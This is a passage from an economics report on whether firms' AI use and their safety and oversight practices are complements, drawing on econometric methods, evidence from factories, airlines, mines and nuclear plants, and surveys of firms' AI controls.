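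This correlation test needs no data on profits, so it is easy to run and popular. But it assumes that managers know which combinations are profitable, and Lokshin and colleagues point out that they may not. If a consultant persuades a hundred banks to buy AI agents and a governance package together, the two will be correlated even if the package is useless.

Hoffreumon, Forman and van Zeebroeck (2023), in *Make or Buy your Artificial Intelligence?*, used a version of the test on 3,143 European firms to see whether buying ready-made AI software and developing it in-house were complements. They found evidence that the two were complements in several sectors, including manufacturing, finance, retail and scientific research, and signs of substitution only in IT. They call their evidence preliminary because they observed each firm only once.

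Whether two practices look like complements also depends on how broadly a study defines each one. A firm rarely buys and builds the same piece of software, so a study of single applications would find more substitution than a study of whole firms. The same should be true of safety. A survey that asks whether a firm "oversees its AI" will probably find that oversight rises with AI use, even if firms that give their agents more power are replacing manual checks with alerts.

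No survey records every relevant trait of a firm. Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, analysed what happens when managers can see differences between firms that researchers can't. They found that the direction of the resulting error depends on whether the practices are complements and on how the hidden returns to each practice are correlated.

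Skilled engineers, for example, make both AI and monitoring cheaper to run. Firms with such engineers will do more of both, which looks like complementarity. Hidden differences can also conceal complementarity. As the worked example showed, a firm with a more capable and much more reliable model may use more AI and less safety even though the two are complements. A researcher who doesn't know which model each firm has might conclude that AI and safety are substitutes.

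### Comparing profits

A researcher with data on profits can test for complementarity more directly, by estimating

profit = β₀ + β₁(AI) + β₂(safety) + β₃(AI × safety) + other traits + error.

The interaction term β₃ measures how much more AI adds to profit at a firm with the safety practice than at one without it. At the bank in the earlier example, wider powers raised profit by £1 million with controls and lowered it by £4 million without them. If four groups of otherwise identical banks, one for each combination of powers and controls, had those differences in profit, β₃ would be 1 − (−4) = 5, or £5 million.

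This estimate requires some banks to have made the mistake of giving an agent wide powers without controls. If every bank had chosen well, there would be no such banks. Lokshin and colleagues therefore say the method is reliable only if a reasonable number of firms use combinations that aren't the best for them, perhaps because they are badly informed or changing is expensive. The correlation test, by contrast, works best when firms choose well.

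Hidden traits cause errors here too. Suppose AI and safety don't interact, but well-run firms earn £2 million more than others. If 80% of the firms with both practices are well run, compared with 40% of the firms with only one and 20% of those with neither, the regression gives a false interaction of £0.4 million. This happens because the share of well-run firms is 20 points higher with one practice than with neither, but 40 points higher with both than with one. If the shares were 80%, 50% and 20%, both differences would be 30 points and the false interaction would disappear.

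Profit is also a poor measure of controls that prevent rare disasters. For example, a control that costs £500,000 a year and removes a 2% yearly chance of losing £50 million would save £1 million a year on average, twice its cost. But in a one-year study with 20 unprotected firms, there is a two-in-three chance that none of them suffers the loss, and the control would then appear to have a cost but no benefit. Even over a longer period, profit leaves out any harm to people outside the firm.

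Data on when firms adopt a practice can help test whether it complements others. In *Three-Way Complementarities*, Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu (2012) combined 11 years of data on the adoption of software for managing employees' performance with a survey of 189 firms about performance pay and HR analytics (the use of data to monitor staff). Adoption was greatest at firms that had both practices. The software was associated with a large productivity gain at firms that had all three, and with less benefit at firms that adopted it alone.

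Productivity rose when the software went into use but not when the firm bought it, which could be years earlier. If successful firms simply had more money to spend on software, productivity should have been higher by the time of the purchase. The timing makes reverse causality less likely, but something else, such as staff training, may have changed when the software went into use.

NYU Stern's *New Research Offers 3-Part Solution to Increase Worker Productivity* reports a gain of 6% from adopting the software and 16% from the full system. The researchers thought these figures were large and suspected that they had missed other practices that go with these three. The sample was also small for this purpose, because three yes-or-no practices make eight combinations, and 189 firms spread evenly across them would leave about 24 in each. The study still suggests that monitoring can make a technology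 more valuable. However, this kind of monitoring is meant to raise output directly, while much AI monitoring is valuable only because it prevents losses.

### Three or more practices

Many studies test practices two at a time, which can mislead when a third practice matters. Suppose logging slows down a bank's AI agent, and so reduces the gain from a more powerful agent by £1 million if nobody reads the logs. If somebody reads them, logging increases that gain by £4 million. If a fifth of banks employ log readers, independently of their other choices, a pairwise test gives an average interaction of zero. If half do, it gives £1.5 million and the researcher reports complements, though neither average is the true interaction at any bank in the sample.

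A proper test has to check the interaction between two practices at every combination of the other practices. Each pair therefore has two conditions to check when there are three practices in total, four when there are four, and 16 when there are six. Lokshin and colleagues designed a test that checks all the conditions for a pair jointly. They tried it on simulated data with 1,000 firms and three practices, repeating the simulation 10,000 times at each of three levels of explanatory power (the share of the differences in performance that the practices account for).

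The joint test correctly classified practices as complements, substitutes or neither 94% of the time when the practices explained about 90% of the differences in performance. Its success rate fell to 83% when they explained half, and to 63% when they explained a tenth. Always answering "complements" would have been right about 38% of the time. Lokshin and colleagues conclude that no test works satisfactorily when practices explain only a small part of performance.

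That is discouraging for AI, because logs and tests probably explain very little of the difference in profits between banks. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts* urges researchers to study many practices together instead of a selected few. This is sound, but each added practice also divides the same firms among more combinations. Studying one narrow activity, such as payments, would help because controls should explain more of the variation in losses from wrong payments than in a whole bank's profit.

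### Finding an outside influence

Athey and Stern show that several of the usual methods can be biased in the same direction, so a correlation test and a profit regression may agree and both be wrong. It helps to use an instrument, an outside influence that changes one practice and affects the other only through that change.

The worked example shows why this method works and comparing firms doesn't. When safety became more expensive, both firms cut it by 0.67, but the firm with c = 0.5 also cut AI by 0.33, while the firm with c = −0.5 raised AI by 0.33. For each firm, the change in AI divided by the change in safety equals c, so the researcher doesn't have to know how much either firm gains from AI or from safety alone.

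The method fails if the outside influence also affects AI directly. Suppose c is 0 and a supplier offers cheaper monitoring together with a better model, so a and b both rise by 0.5. AI and safety then both rise by 0.5, and the calculation gives 1 instead of 0.

*Estimating Management Practice Complementarity between Decentralization and Performance Pay* (Hong, Kueng and Yang, 2015) uses income tax as an instrument to test whether firms that pay for performance also let employees make more decisions. Theory gives conflicting answers. A firm faces a similar choice with an AI agent, since in both cases it can hand over authority more safely if something else keeps the agent or employee acting as the firm wants.

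Canada's provinces set their own income tax rates and brackets, and some tax high incomes much more heavily than ordinary ones. Steeper taxes make bonuses more expensive for firms. For an employee to keep $700 of a bonus, the firm must pay $1,000 if the tax rate is 30% and $1,400 if it is 50%. Firms in provinces with steeper taxes should therefore use less performance pay, and in the data they did. Hong and colleagues assume that the steepness of the tax affects who makes decisions only through its effect on performance pay.

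A national survey asked workplaces who normally made 12 kinds of decision, from planning the day's work to developing products. The table shows how the number of decisions each group made alone changed with performance pay, using 11,684 observations from 2003 and 2005.

| Who decides alone | Ordinary regression | With the tax instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Owner or headquarters | −1.94 | −5.84 |
| Managers | +0.89 | +5.29 |
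| Other employees | +0.05 | −1.97 |

Performance pay and delegation by owners are therefore complements on average, but the authority went to managers, and other employees lost some of theirs. Someone who asked only whether firms had "decentralised" would have missed this.

The ordinary regression could have overstated the link between bonuses and delegation, because skilled employees make both work better. It could also have understated the link, because a very able owner might run a good bonus scheme and still make most decisions personally. The estimate with the instrument is larger, which suggests that the second error mattered more, although Hong and colleagues add that poor measurement of performance pay could also have lowered the ordinary estimate. The larger estimate also applies only to firms whose pay schemes respond to tax, and those firms may not be typical.

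Provinces differ in more than their taxes, so Hong and colleagues also compared workplaces in the same province whose headquarters were in different provinces. This comparison had only 1,540 observations. The estimated fall in decisions made by the owner or headquarters alone was 8.5, with a standard error of 2.1, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In a separate analysis, firms that adopted performance pay because of lower tax progressivity were 18 percentage points more likely to have introduced a company-wide quality programme in the past year. A quality programme is closer to a safety practice, but Hong and colleagues warn that taxes might affect such changes directly.

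Athey and Stern's remedy is to jointly estimate an equation for productivity and equations for the firm's choice of each practice. This method uses more of the available information but still requires outside influences unrelated to the hidden differences between firms.

### Firms with no AI to monitor

A firm without AI has no AI to monitor, so using AI and monitoring it are correlated partly by definition. Suppose that 240 of 1,000 firms use AI and 96 of those monitor it. The correlation between use and monitoring is then 0.58, which most researchers would call strong. But it would be well above zero even if firms became less careful as their AI grew more powerful.

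Comparing how intensively firms use AI with how intensively they oversee it is more informative than comparing whether they do each at all, because a firm without AI has no AI to oversee. For a bank, the first measure could be the share of payments its AI agent sends without approval, and the second could be the hours staff spend investigating alerts. Studying general practices that a firm might adopt without AI, such as formal risk assessment, also avoids this built-in link, but those practices may have little to do with how the firm controls its AI.

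The researcher also has to choose whether to measure total oversight or oversight per unit of AI. In Choi's breach model, a firm that buys any security spends in proportion to its AI use at a given capability, so total spending rises with use while spending per unit stays the same. The total is the right measure for testing complementarity, and the amount per unit shows whether precautions keep pace with use.

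Leaving out firms that don't use AI can create a new error. A firm with weak controls may adopt AI only if it expects an unusually large gain, and such a firm will probably use AI heavily. Among users, weak controls would then be correlated with heavy use, even if better controls would lead each firm to use AI more.

### Two designs for AI

A law that applies to some firms before others could serve as an instrument for safety practices. Suppose banks with at least 250 employees must test their AI systems and review samples of the systems' work starting next January, while smaller banks have two more years to comply. Researchers could follow banks that already use AI and are just above or just below the threshold.

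| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AI actions reviewed, before | 5% | 5% |
| AI actions reviewed, after | 15% | 7% |
| Payments sent without approval, before | 10% | 10% |
| Payments sent without approval, after | 16% | 13% |

The smaller banks show roughly what would have happened without the law. Reviews rose 8 percentage points more at the larger banks than at the smaller ones, and payments without approval rose 3 points more. Oversight and AI authority rose together, so they are complements. They would be substitutes if the larger banks had expanded their agents' authority less than the smaller banks did.

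Real laws rarely make the test this simple. A rule that covers only AI users partly discourages AI use itself, because a bank can avoid the rule by dropping its agent. That would make complements look like substitutes. A better instrument would be a rule requiring logs and access controls on all of a bank's computer systems, whether or not it uses AI. Banks may also prepare long before the deadline, so the comparison has to start early. If banks comply only on paper, the share of actions reviewed won't change, and the law can't serve as an instrument.

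Researchers could also use a sudden price cut that reaches some firms and not others. If one cloud company made its monitoring tools free, they could see whether its customers then gave their agents more authority than a rival's customers did. They could test the reverse by checking whether firms increase oversight when one supplier cuts the price of its model. A price cut on an existing model is better for this than a new release, because a new model may also make fewer mistakes and so need less oversight.

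Cheaper tools also leave a firm with more money, and it may use more AI for that reason alone. This effect is small if the tools were a small part of its budget. A shortage of engineers is a more serious problem. In the earlier example, where the firm had a fixed total of four teams, more expensive safety led it to use more AI even though c was 0.5. Researchers would therefore need to record staffing as well as prices, and follow firms for longer than one budget cycle. The cloud company could remove most doubts about hidden differences between customers by randomly choosing which of them got the free tools first.

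It is unclear whether anyone used either design in 2025 or 2026 to study AI and safety practices. The 2026 studies by Choi and by Smith and colleagues used neither. Both designs also need data on how much authority firms give AI, and Choi found that these data are missing. Official surveys could start to collect them with questions to AI users about what share of the AI's actions take effect without approval and what share somebody checks afterwards.

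## What other hazardous industries show about safety under cost pressure

Factories, mines, airlines and nuclear plants have decades of accident records, which AI lacks, so economists can study how cost pressure affects their safety. Most of these studies count injuries or accidents, because few companies record their safety spending separately. A rise in injuries may therefore reflect longer hours or newer workers as well as fewer precautions.

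### When cash runs short

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched American workplace injury records to the accounts of 2,251 firms from 2002 to 2009, giving 43,721 yearly observations of individual workplaces. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22% of its assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. The estimate compares each workplace with itself over time, so it can't be explained by some workplaces always being more dangerous than others. Injuries rose after debt did, not before, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt.

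A firm might still run up debt and neglect its machines in the same years because its managers are bad at both. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for events that changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004, Congress let firms bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Injury rates fell at firms with such profits, compared with similar firms that had none.
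- In late 2007, credit markets seized up. Injury rates rose at firms that happened to have a lot of debt due within a year.
- Rising oil prices gave oil companies more cash for their other businesses, and injury rates in those businesses fell.

Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow, about 15% of assets, would cut injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. The actual changes in cash flow were smaller, and the tax holiday cut injuries by only about 2.4%. The tax holiday is the most reliable of the three tests because injury rates in the two groups had moved almost identically beforehand. In the credit crisis test they had not, and the oil test includes only 19 oil companies. Still, the three tests have different flaws, and all of them link more cash to fewer injuries.

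Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury also costs the firm about $99,000, through higher wages for dangerous work, lost production and other expenses, though they warn that the figure depends on many assumptions. If it is roughly right, firms short of cash were probably giving up precautions worth paying for, like the bank that dismissed its alert investigators. As the theory predicts, a tight budget can lead firms to cut precautions even when safety and output are complements.

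Cohn and Wardlaw discuss an older, smaller study that found that firms with more debt committed fewer safety violations. They suggest that a firm can cut safety in ways that injure workers without breaking a rule. An AI firm could likewise keep its policies and committees but dismiss the people who read the logs, and an auditor who checked only the paperwork would see no change.

Pressure can also come from lenders. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces become more dangerous after a firm breaks the conditions of a loan, which gives its creditors more power to demand cost cuts.

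Smaller airlines, at least, show a similar pattern. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's profits. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures. The estimate was only marginally significant, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average, so the result is unlikely to reflect only differences between well-run and badly run airlines.

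Rose found no clear effect of profits on accidents at the largest airlines. These airlines may have been able to borrow more easily, or federal inspectors may have watched them more closely. Accident risk also didn't rise after Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978. The study's main weakness is that profits didn't vary at random, so a change in an airline's routes or fleet might have affected both profits and accidents.

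### When a target is close or business is booming

Firms that aren't short of cash can also cut back on safety to reach a target. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, used federal data on individual workplaces and found higher injury rates at firms that met or just beat analysts' earnings forecasts than at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. Ozel put the difference at 10% to 15% in a university press release, *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations* (2017). The firms with more injuries also had heavier workloads and unusually large cuts in discretionary spending, which is the easiest kind to postpone.

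Managers have good reason to fear narrowly missing an earnings forecast. eBay's share price fell 22% when its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 were one cent below forecast, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

Injuries were highest at firms whose earnings were close to the forecast. Pressure to reach the target explains this better than good or bad business alone, which should make injuries rise or fall steadily as earnings improve. But firms were not randomly assigned to land just above their forecasts, so a late rush of orders could have raised both earnings and injuries at some of them.

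Madsen's later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found a similar pattern. Airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their target, according to a BYU news release. Each 10% deviation from the target, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. This revises Rose's result that higher profits were associated with fewer accidents at smaller airlines. An airline just short of its target might reach it by postponing some maintenance, while an airline far below has little to gain from doing so.

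High demand, like a shortage of cash, can make work more dangerous. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studies how American mines respond when their output becomes more valuable, using swings in world metal prices, which no single mine controls. Higher prices substantially increased injury rates and violations of safety rules. Extra cash reduced injuries when it came without a rise in the value of the mine's current output.

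This study comes closer than the others to the test described earlier because it separates the effect of more valuable output from the effect of extra cash. The mines' response to extra cash suggests that some mine operators wanted more safety than they could afford. But when prices rose, the revenue lost by taking time away from mining outweighed the benefit of having more money to spend. New workers and longer shifts may explain some of the injuries, but probably not all of the violations.

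### Nuclear plants after deregulation

Nuclear power offers evidence that competition needn't harm safety. From the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half the country's reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at these reactors with changes at those that stayed under price regulation, and found that safety improved after the sales while the reactors generated more electricity.

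In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) explains that fires, unplanned power changes, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure all fell. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare. Output, which economists had measured separately, rose by 10 percentage points, and running the reactors more could have led to more accidents.

Hausman's explanation is that unsafe events lead to long shutdowns, which are very expensive for an owner that depends on selling power. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour, so each idle day costs its owner $960,000 in sales. If skipping some maintenance would save $2 million a year but add five percentage points to the chance of a 60-day shutdown, the owner would lose about $2.9 million in expected sales and should keep the maintenance. A price-regulated utility could pass much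 of both the saving and the loss on to its customers, so it would have less reason to care about either.

The incentive depends on a regulator willing to close an unsafe plant. If skipping the maintenance added only two percentage points to the chance of a shutdown, the expected loss would be about $1.2 million and the cut would be profitable. It would also be profitable at a plant due to close soon, which has few future sales to lose. Hausman gives both warnings and adds that the risk of a catastrophe can't be measured directly. Even in a competitive market, owners would have too little reason to prevent a catastrophe because their liability for one is limited.

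Later work weakens the claim that safety improved. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) re-examined emergency shutdowns, one of the main measures of reactor safety. After correcting several problems with the data and methods, they found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant once they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The finding that safety didn't get measurably worse is better supported than the finding that it improved.

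The American experience may also be unusual. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, found that the effect of market reforms on reactors' reliability varied widely between countries, with the clearest gains in the United States and Canada. A report by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on deregulated airlines, railways and British nuclear plants concluded that safety could be maintained, especially where it also helped productivity. But it found some harm in all three industries, involving financial pressure, mergers, contractors and job cuts.

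American reactors were closely monitored well before the sales. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the NRC stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). Plant owners also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants. Wolak and Taylor partly credit INPO's monitoring and incentives for the industry's relative success in managing risk.

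The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) relies mostly on peer pressure, but its inspections now also affect what plants pay for insurance, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains. INPO once helped force out a plant owner's chief executive by passing damning information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The operators already had liability cover when the Three Mile Island accident happened, so insurance alone hadn't been enough to prevent it.

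### Random inspections

Comparing inspected and uninspected firms is misleading because firms that invite inspectors may be safer already, and regulators often visit the most dangerous ones. California's safety regulator, however, chose some workplaces for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen.

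Levine (2012) told Congress that inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or firm survival, but with only 409 pairs of inspected and uninspected firms, they could have missed a small loss of jobs.

The same team then studied a federal lottery covering 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years, or 4% fewer among those inspectors visited. The result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), and again there was no significant effect on business. The 4% is probably too low, because inspectors later visited 24% of the workplaces not chosen in the lottery.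 A rough correction would raise it to about 5%.

In the published version of the federal study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) give a larger estimate. They found that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. They calculate that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many by better choosing which workplaces to inspect.

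By the smaller estimate, an inspection costing about $3,400 prevented 0.8 injuries, so the regulator paid only about $4,300 for each injury prevented. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that an injury costs the firm roughly $99,000. This comparison leaves out what firms spent fixing the problems inspectors found. But unless those repairs were very expensive, some firms had been neglecting precautions that would have paid for themselves.

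### What separates the cases

The table compares the cases on three features that might explain the results. The entries in the middle columns are rough judgements.

| Case | Does an accident stop production? | Who bears the harm? | Who can see safety slipping? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories short of cash | Usually only briefly | Workers, and partly the firm | Mostly the firm itself | More injuries |
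| Small airlines with low profits | Partly | Passengers, crew and the airline | Inspectors, to some extent | More accidents |
| Mines when prices are high | Sometimes | Workers, and partly the mine | Inspectors, to some extent | More injuries and violations |
| Reactors selling at market prices | Yes, often for weeks | The owner for small faults, mostly the public for a catastrophe | Inspectors on site, and other owners | No measurable harm to safety |
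| Workplaces chosen for inspection | Usually only briefly | Workers, and partly the firm | Inspectors, for a time | Fewer injuries |

Factories cut safety when cash was short, even though they bore part of the cost of injuries. The cuts saved money immediately, while the benefits of safety were slow to arrive and hard for investors to see. Inspections mainly changed what outsiders could see and punish, and they reduced injuries by somewhere between 3% and 9%. Reactors differ from factories in how much of the cost they bear, how quickly and visibly the benefits arrive, and what outsiders can see and punish, so we can't tell from their record which of these matters most.

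The contrast between mines and reactors probably depends on whether safety work stops production for longer than the accidents it prevents would. Suppose a weekly check halts work for two hours and prevents three hours of breakdowns on average. The firm gains an hour of production a week, worth $10,000 at today's prices and $20,000 if prices double, so the check and production are complements. If the check prevented only one hour of breakdowns, the firm would lose $10,000 of production a week, and $20,000 after prices doubled. A boom would then give the firm a stronger reason to skip the check, even if it also prevented injuries.

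### How far the evidence carries over to AI

The same calculation gives different results for a bank's controls and some of an AI developer's. Logs and alerts barely slow the bank's agent, but they can prevent a failure that would force the bank to switch it off. In the earlier example, letting the agent move money saved £10 million a year in staff time, so the bank would lose £2.5 million from a three-month suspension. The nuclear result should therefore apply reasonably well to these controls. The incentive is weaker than at a reactor, though, because the bank could go back to its read-only agent within hours and keep part of the benefit.

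A developer's tests for weapons knowledge are more like the mine's safety work in a boom. They can delay a release by weeks, and skipping them will rarely interrupt sales. The mining study is probably a better guide to a well-funded developer than the studies of firms short of cash, because the main drawback of testing for such a developer is delay. Cohn and Wardlaw's results apply more directly to start-ups that can't raise money and to ordinary firms that lose part of their budget for monitoring AI. In both cases, the direction of the effect is more likely to carry over to AI than its size, which was measured using injuries such as falls, cuts and sprains.

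Caskey and Ozel's finding needs the least adjustment to apply to AI firms. Any listed company faces earnings forecasts, and a team slightly behind on a launch date can face the same temptation. Their result and Madsen's suggest watching teams just short of a target as well as firms in the worst financial trouble.

The inspection results are harder to apply to AI because models are replaced so often. A guard fitted to a machine protects workers for years, which helps explain why one visit could reduce injuries for so long. A bank whose AI agent passes an inspection in January may be running a different model by June. Inspections could have a longer-lasting effect if inspectors checked the agent's permission system and whether the bank repeats its tests after each update, since both can outlast any one model.

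A flaw in a widely used model can also reach every customer at once, whereas a missing machine guard endangers workers at only one factory. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious failure every year. If the failures are independent, about ten firms fail each year and the danger is visible. If all the firms use the same model and fail together, the average is still ten a year, but there is a 90% chance that a whole decade passes without any failure. A manager looking for savings could easily conclude, mistakenly, that this record proves the controls are unnecessary. On the other hand, the supplier has a reason to prevent such failures because it could lose all its customers at once, and it can fix every copy with one update.

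The scarcity of AI accident statistics affects firms as well as researchers. American employers covered by the safety law have to log injuries, and Cohn and Wardlaw used those logs to track injuries across thousands of workplaces. Rose had data on about 980 airline accidents and still got an imprecise result. Without comparable records for AI, lenders, customers and insurers can't easily tell when a firm has cut its safety controls, so the firm can save money without paying more for credit or insurance.

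The case for relying on firms' own interests is even weaker when nobody can trace the harm. An injured worker knows who the employer is, and the employer's insurance costs rise. But an applicant wrongly refused a loan may never learn that an AI system made the decision, and a hospital may never find out which model helped criminals break into its network. The firm then pays for almost none of the damage, so being careful doesn't earn it a cleaner injury record or a lower insurance bill. To reduce such harms, inspectors would have to check the firm's testing and access controls directly instead of waiting for accidents to appear in its records.

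## What surveys of firms that use AI show

Researchers have no equivalent of injury logs for AI, so nearly all the evidence on how ordinary firms control it comes from asking their managers. Most answers suggest that firms have adopted AI faster than they have built controls around it, but the reason is harder to establish.

### Security practices in Britain

The most representative figures are in the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The research company Ipsos surveyed 2,112 businesses for it in late 2025 and found that 21% had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering them. Of the businesses in these three groups, 24% had security practices to manage the risks of AI, another 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to.

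Firms that are only considering AI have nothing to protect yet, so the share with security practices may be higher among actual users, but not by much. Firms with these practices make up about 7.4% of all businesses (24% of 31%), so even if all of them already used AI, they would be only about 35% of users. At least roughly two-thirds of AI users therefore reported no security practices for it.

Some of those users may still have protected their AI with ordinary controls. Across all businesses, 73% restricted administrator rights and 48% did some form of security monitoring. If a firm's access rules keep its chatbot out of customer records, they limit the damage the chatbot can do, even if the firm wrote them without AI in mind.

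Many firms may also see little to gain from special precautions. Half the businesses that had suffered a breach or attack of any kind said the most disruptive one cost them nothing, and only about one in twenty said it cost £4,000 or more. In Choi's model, a firm that expects losses this small spends nothing on security. But these figures include attacks that never got past the firm's defences, and DSIT warns that a survey of this size measures rare, very expensive incidents badly. The figures also come from a period when few firms used AI agents.

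Larger businesses adopt both AI and security practices more often, as the table shows. The security practices are general ones that a firm might have even if it didn't use AI.

| | All businesses | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have adopted some AI tools | 21% | 39% | 45% |
| Assess cyber security risks | 30% | 62% | 72% |
| Do some security monitoring | 48% | 80% | 91% |
| Have a formal incident response plan | 25% | 57% | 76% |
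| Review the risks from immediate suppliers | 15% | 30% | 48% |

This is joint adoption, but size alone could explain it.

A firm that relies on its supplier's testing of an AI system ought to find out what the supplier tested. Yet only 15% of all businesses, and fewer than half of large ones, formally review the cyber risks from their immediate suppliers.

Some firms in DSIT's interviews held back for lack of trust, while others went ahead anyway. A small utilities or production business ran only one AI system, a website chatbot that it described as "very restricted", and called its adoption of AI "a slow burn process". This would be expected of a firm that values controls but doesn't have them yet. A medium-sized wholesale or retail business bought customer-management software that didn't support multi-factor authentication, even though the interviewee had pointed this out beforehand. The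 software wasn't necessarily AI, but the firm faced the same choice of whether to adopt a useful product that lacked a control.

### What human checking means

Most British firms that use AI say that people check its work. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* is based on 3,500 telephone interviews, conducted between February and May 2025, with businesses that had at least five employees. At the time, 16% of these businesses used AI. Of those that did, 84% reported at least some human input or checking, 67% a significant amount, and 2% none.

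The two questions are about different things, so this result can be consistent with the 24% that have security practices. Someone who reads an AI-drafted email before sending it has checked the output, but that check doesn't stop the email system from leaking data.

The high rate of checking, 84%, probably reflects the AI's limited authority more than the firms' carefulness. Of the firms using AI, 85% used it to process or generate language, while only 7% used agents. A person has to do something with a draft anyway, so reading it takes little extra effort. Checking everything an agent does takes far more, so a careful firm that moved from drafts to agents would check a smaller share of the AI's work and rely more on permissions and alerts. A fall in the rate of checking over the next few years would not by itself show that firms had become careless.

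The figure may also be too high. Interviewers spoke to the person responsible for technology, who can't report on tools that staff use without permission. Among managers at large companies, 45% believe that their people use AI output without checking whether it is accurate or suitable, according to *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026). The two results can both be true, because a firm may require checks that some of its employees skip.

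Of the 645 businesses in DSIT's research that had adopted AI tools, 71% said they had considered doing so for about a year beforehand. This group may include firms that decided within weeks and had little time to prepare, because the question asked for an answer to the nearest year and one year was the shortest period reported. In follow-up interviews, most businesses said that their concerns about trusting AI had not prevented or delayed its deployment.

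Official figures from other countries provide more information about AI adoption than about controls. Even the European Commission's question about automated decisions on staff measures how much authority firms give their software rather than how well they monitor it.

### Good management is not the same as safety

Regression studies of AI adoption look for complements in a firm's management, skills and other technology, rather than in its safety practices. In *More than just plug and play*, Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) scored 1,292 British firms from 0 to 1 on how they were managed in 2020, then checked which of them used AI in 2023. Among firms of similar size, age, industry, region and productivity, a management score 0.1 higher was associated with a 2.6 percentage point higher chance of using AI. The researchers left out firms that considered AI irrelevant or had only tested it,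 which raised the share of AI users in the sample to about a third.

Two parts of the score, how firms tracked performance indicators and how they set targets, had a statistically significant link with AI use. Promotion and training policies and the way firms learned from problems had no significant link. The overall score didn't significantly predict the use of robots, specialised software or specialised equipment, and it predicted cloud computing less than half as strongly as AI. Coyle and colleagues conclude that their result doesn't just reflect well-run firms buying more technology of every kind.

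That conclusion is reasonable but not certain. About three-quarters of firms already used cloud computing, which left little variation in adoption for management to explain, and an established technology may need less managing than a new one. The researchers raise both possibilities. They measured management three years earlier, so AI is unlikely to have caused the higher scores, but an ambitious new director could still have improved management first and bought AI later.

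The study by Coyle and colleagues measures management quality, not safety practices. They use "monitoring" to mean tracking indicators and targets for the business and its staff. A factory that reviews its delivery times every week would score well even if nobody had tested its AI. The sample also excludes financial services, so it includes no firms like the bank in the earlier examples.

The result still matters for the safety question because differences in management quality could make AI and safety look like complements when they aren't. A firm that already tracks its error rates can probably monitor an AI agent more cheaply than one that tracks nothing. Any study of AI and safety should therefore also measure management quality, for which firm size alone is a poor proxy.

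The complements to AI also depend on the kind of AI. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) linked Danish business surveys from 2023 and 2024 to official records of each firm's workforce in 2022. Firms with more university graduates in science and engineering were more likely to adopt machine learning and similar technologies. Generative AI was more common at firms with more graduates in other subjects. Workforce education mainly predicted whether a firm adopted AI at all, while firm size and existing digital technology also predicted how many kinds it used.

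This suggests that controls will lag furthest behind adoption at firms that buy ready-made generative AI. Generative AI needs little technical infrastructure, so a law or marketing firm can adopt it without employing anyone who could test it or build a permission system. A manufacturer that trains its own model to find faulty parts already has engineers who know how it can fail. Pulito and colleagues' main findings don't cover safety, so they can't confirm this prediction.

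*From AI Adoption to Exploitation* (Ameye, Bughin and van Zeebroeck, 2024) models rival firms that first experiment with AI and later use it at scale, and estimates the model's main relationships from data. Technology such as cloud computing mattered more for experimenting with AI than for using it at scale. At scale, organisational complements became important and competition had a stronger effect.

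The complements that Ameye and colleagues report on don't include safety practices. But if governance works like other organisational complements, a firm can manage without much of it during a pilot and will need it when it extends AI to the whole business. Competition would then push the firm to hurry when it most needs controls. A lag between adoption and controls would be harmless during a pilot but dangerous during full deployment, and researchers can't tell the two cases apart using a survey that counts pilots and full deployments together.

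### What the consultancies' surveys found

Most surveys that ask about AI agents and their controls come from companies that sell help with governing them. EY, the accounting and consulting firm, published several in 2026. In September, it announced that companies were introducing autonomous AI faster than they were building oversight (EY, 2026). The respondents were 202 senior decision-makers at American public companies worth more than $1 billion (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*).

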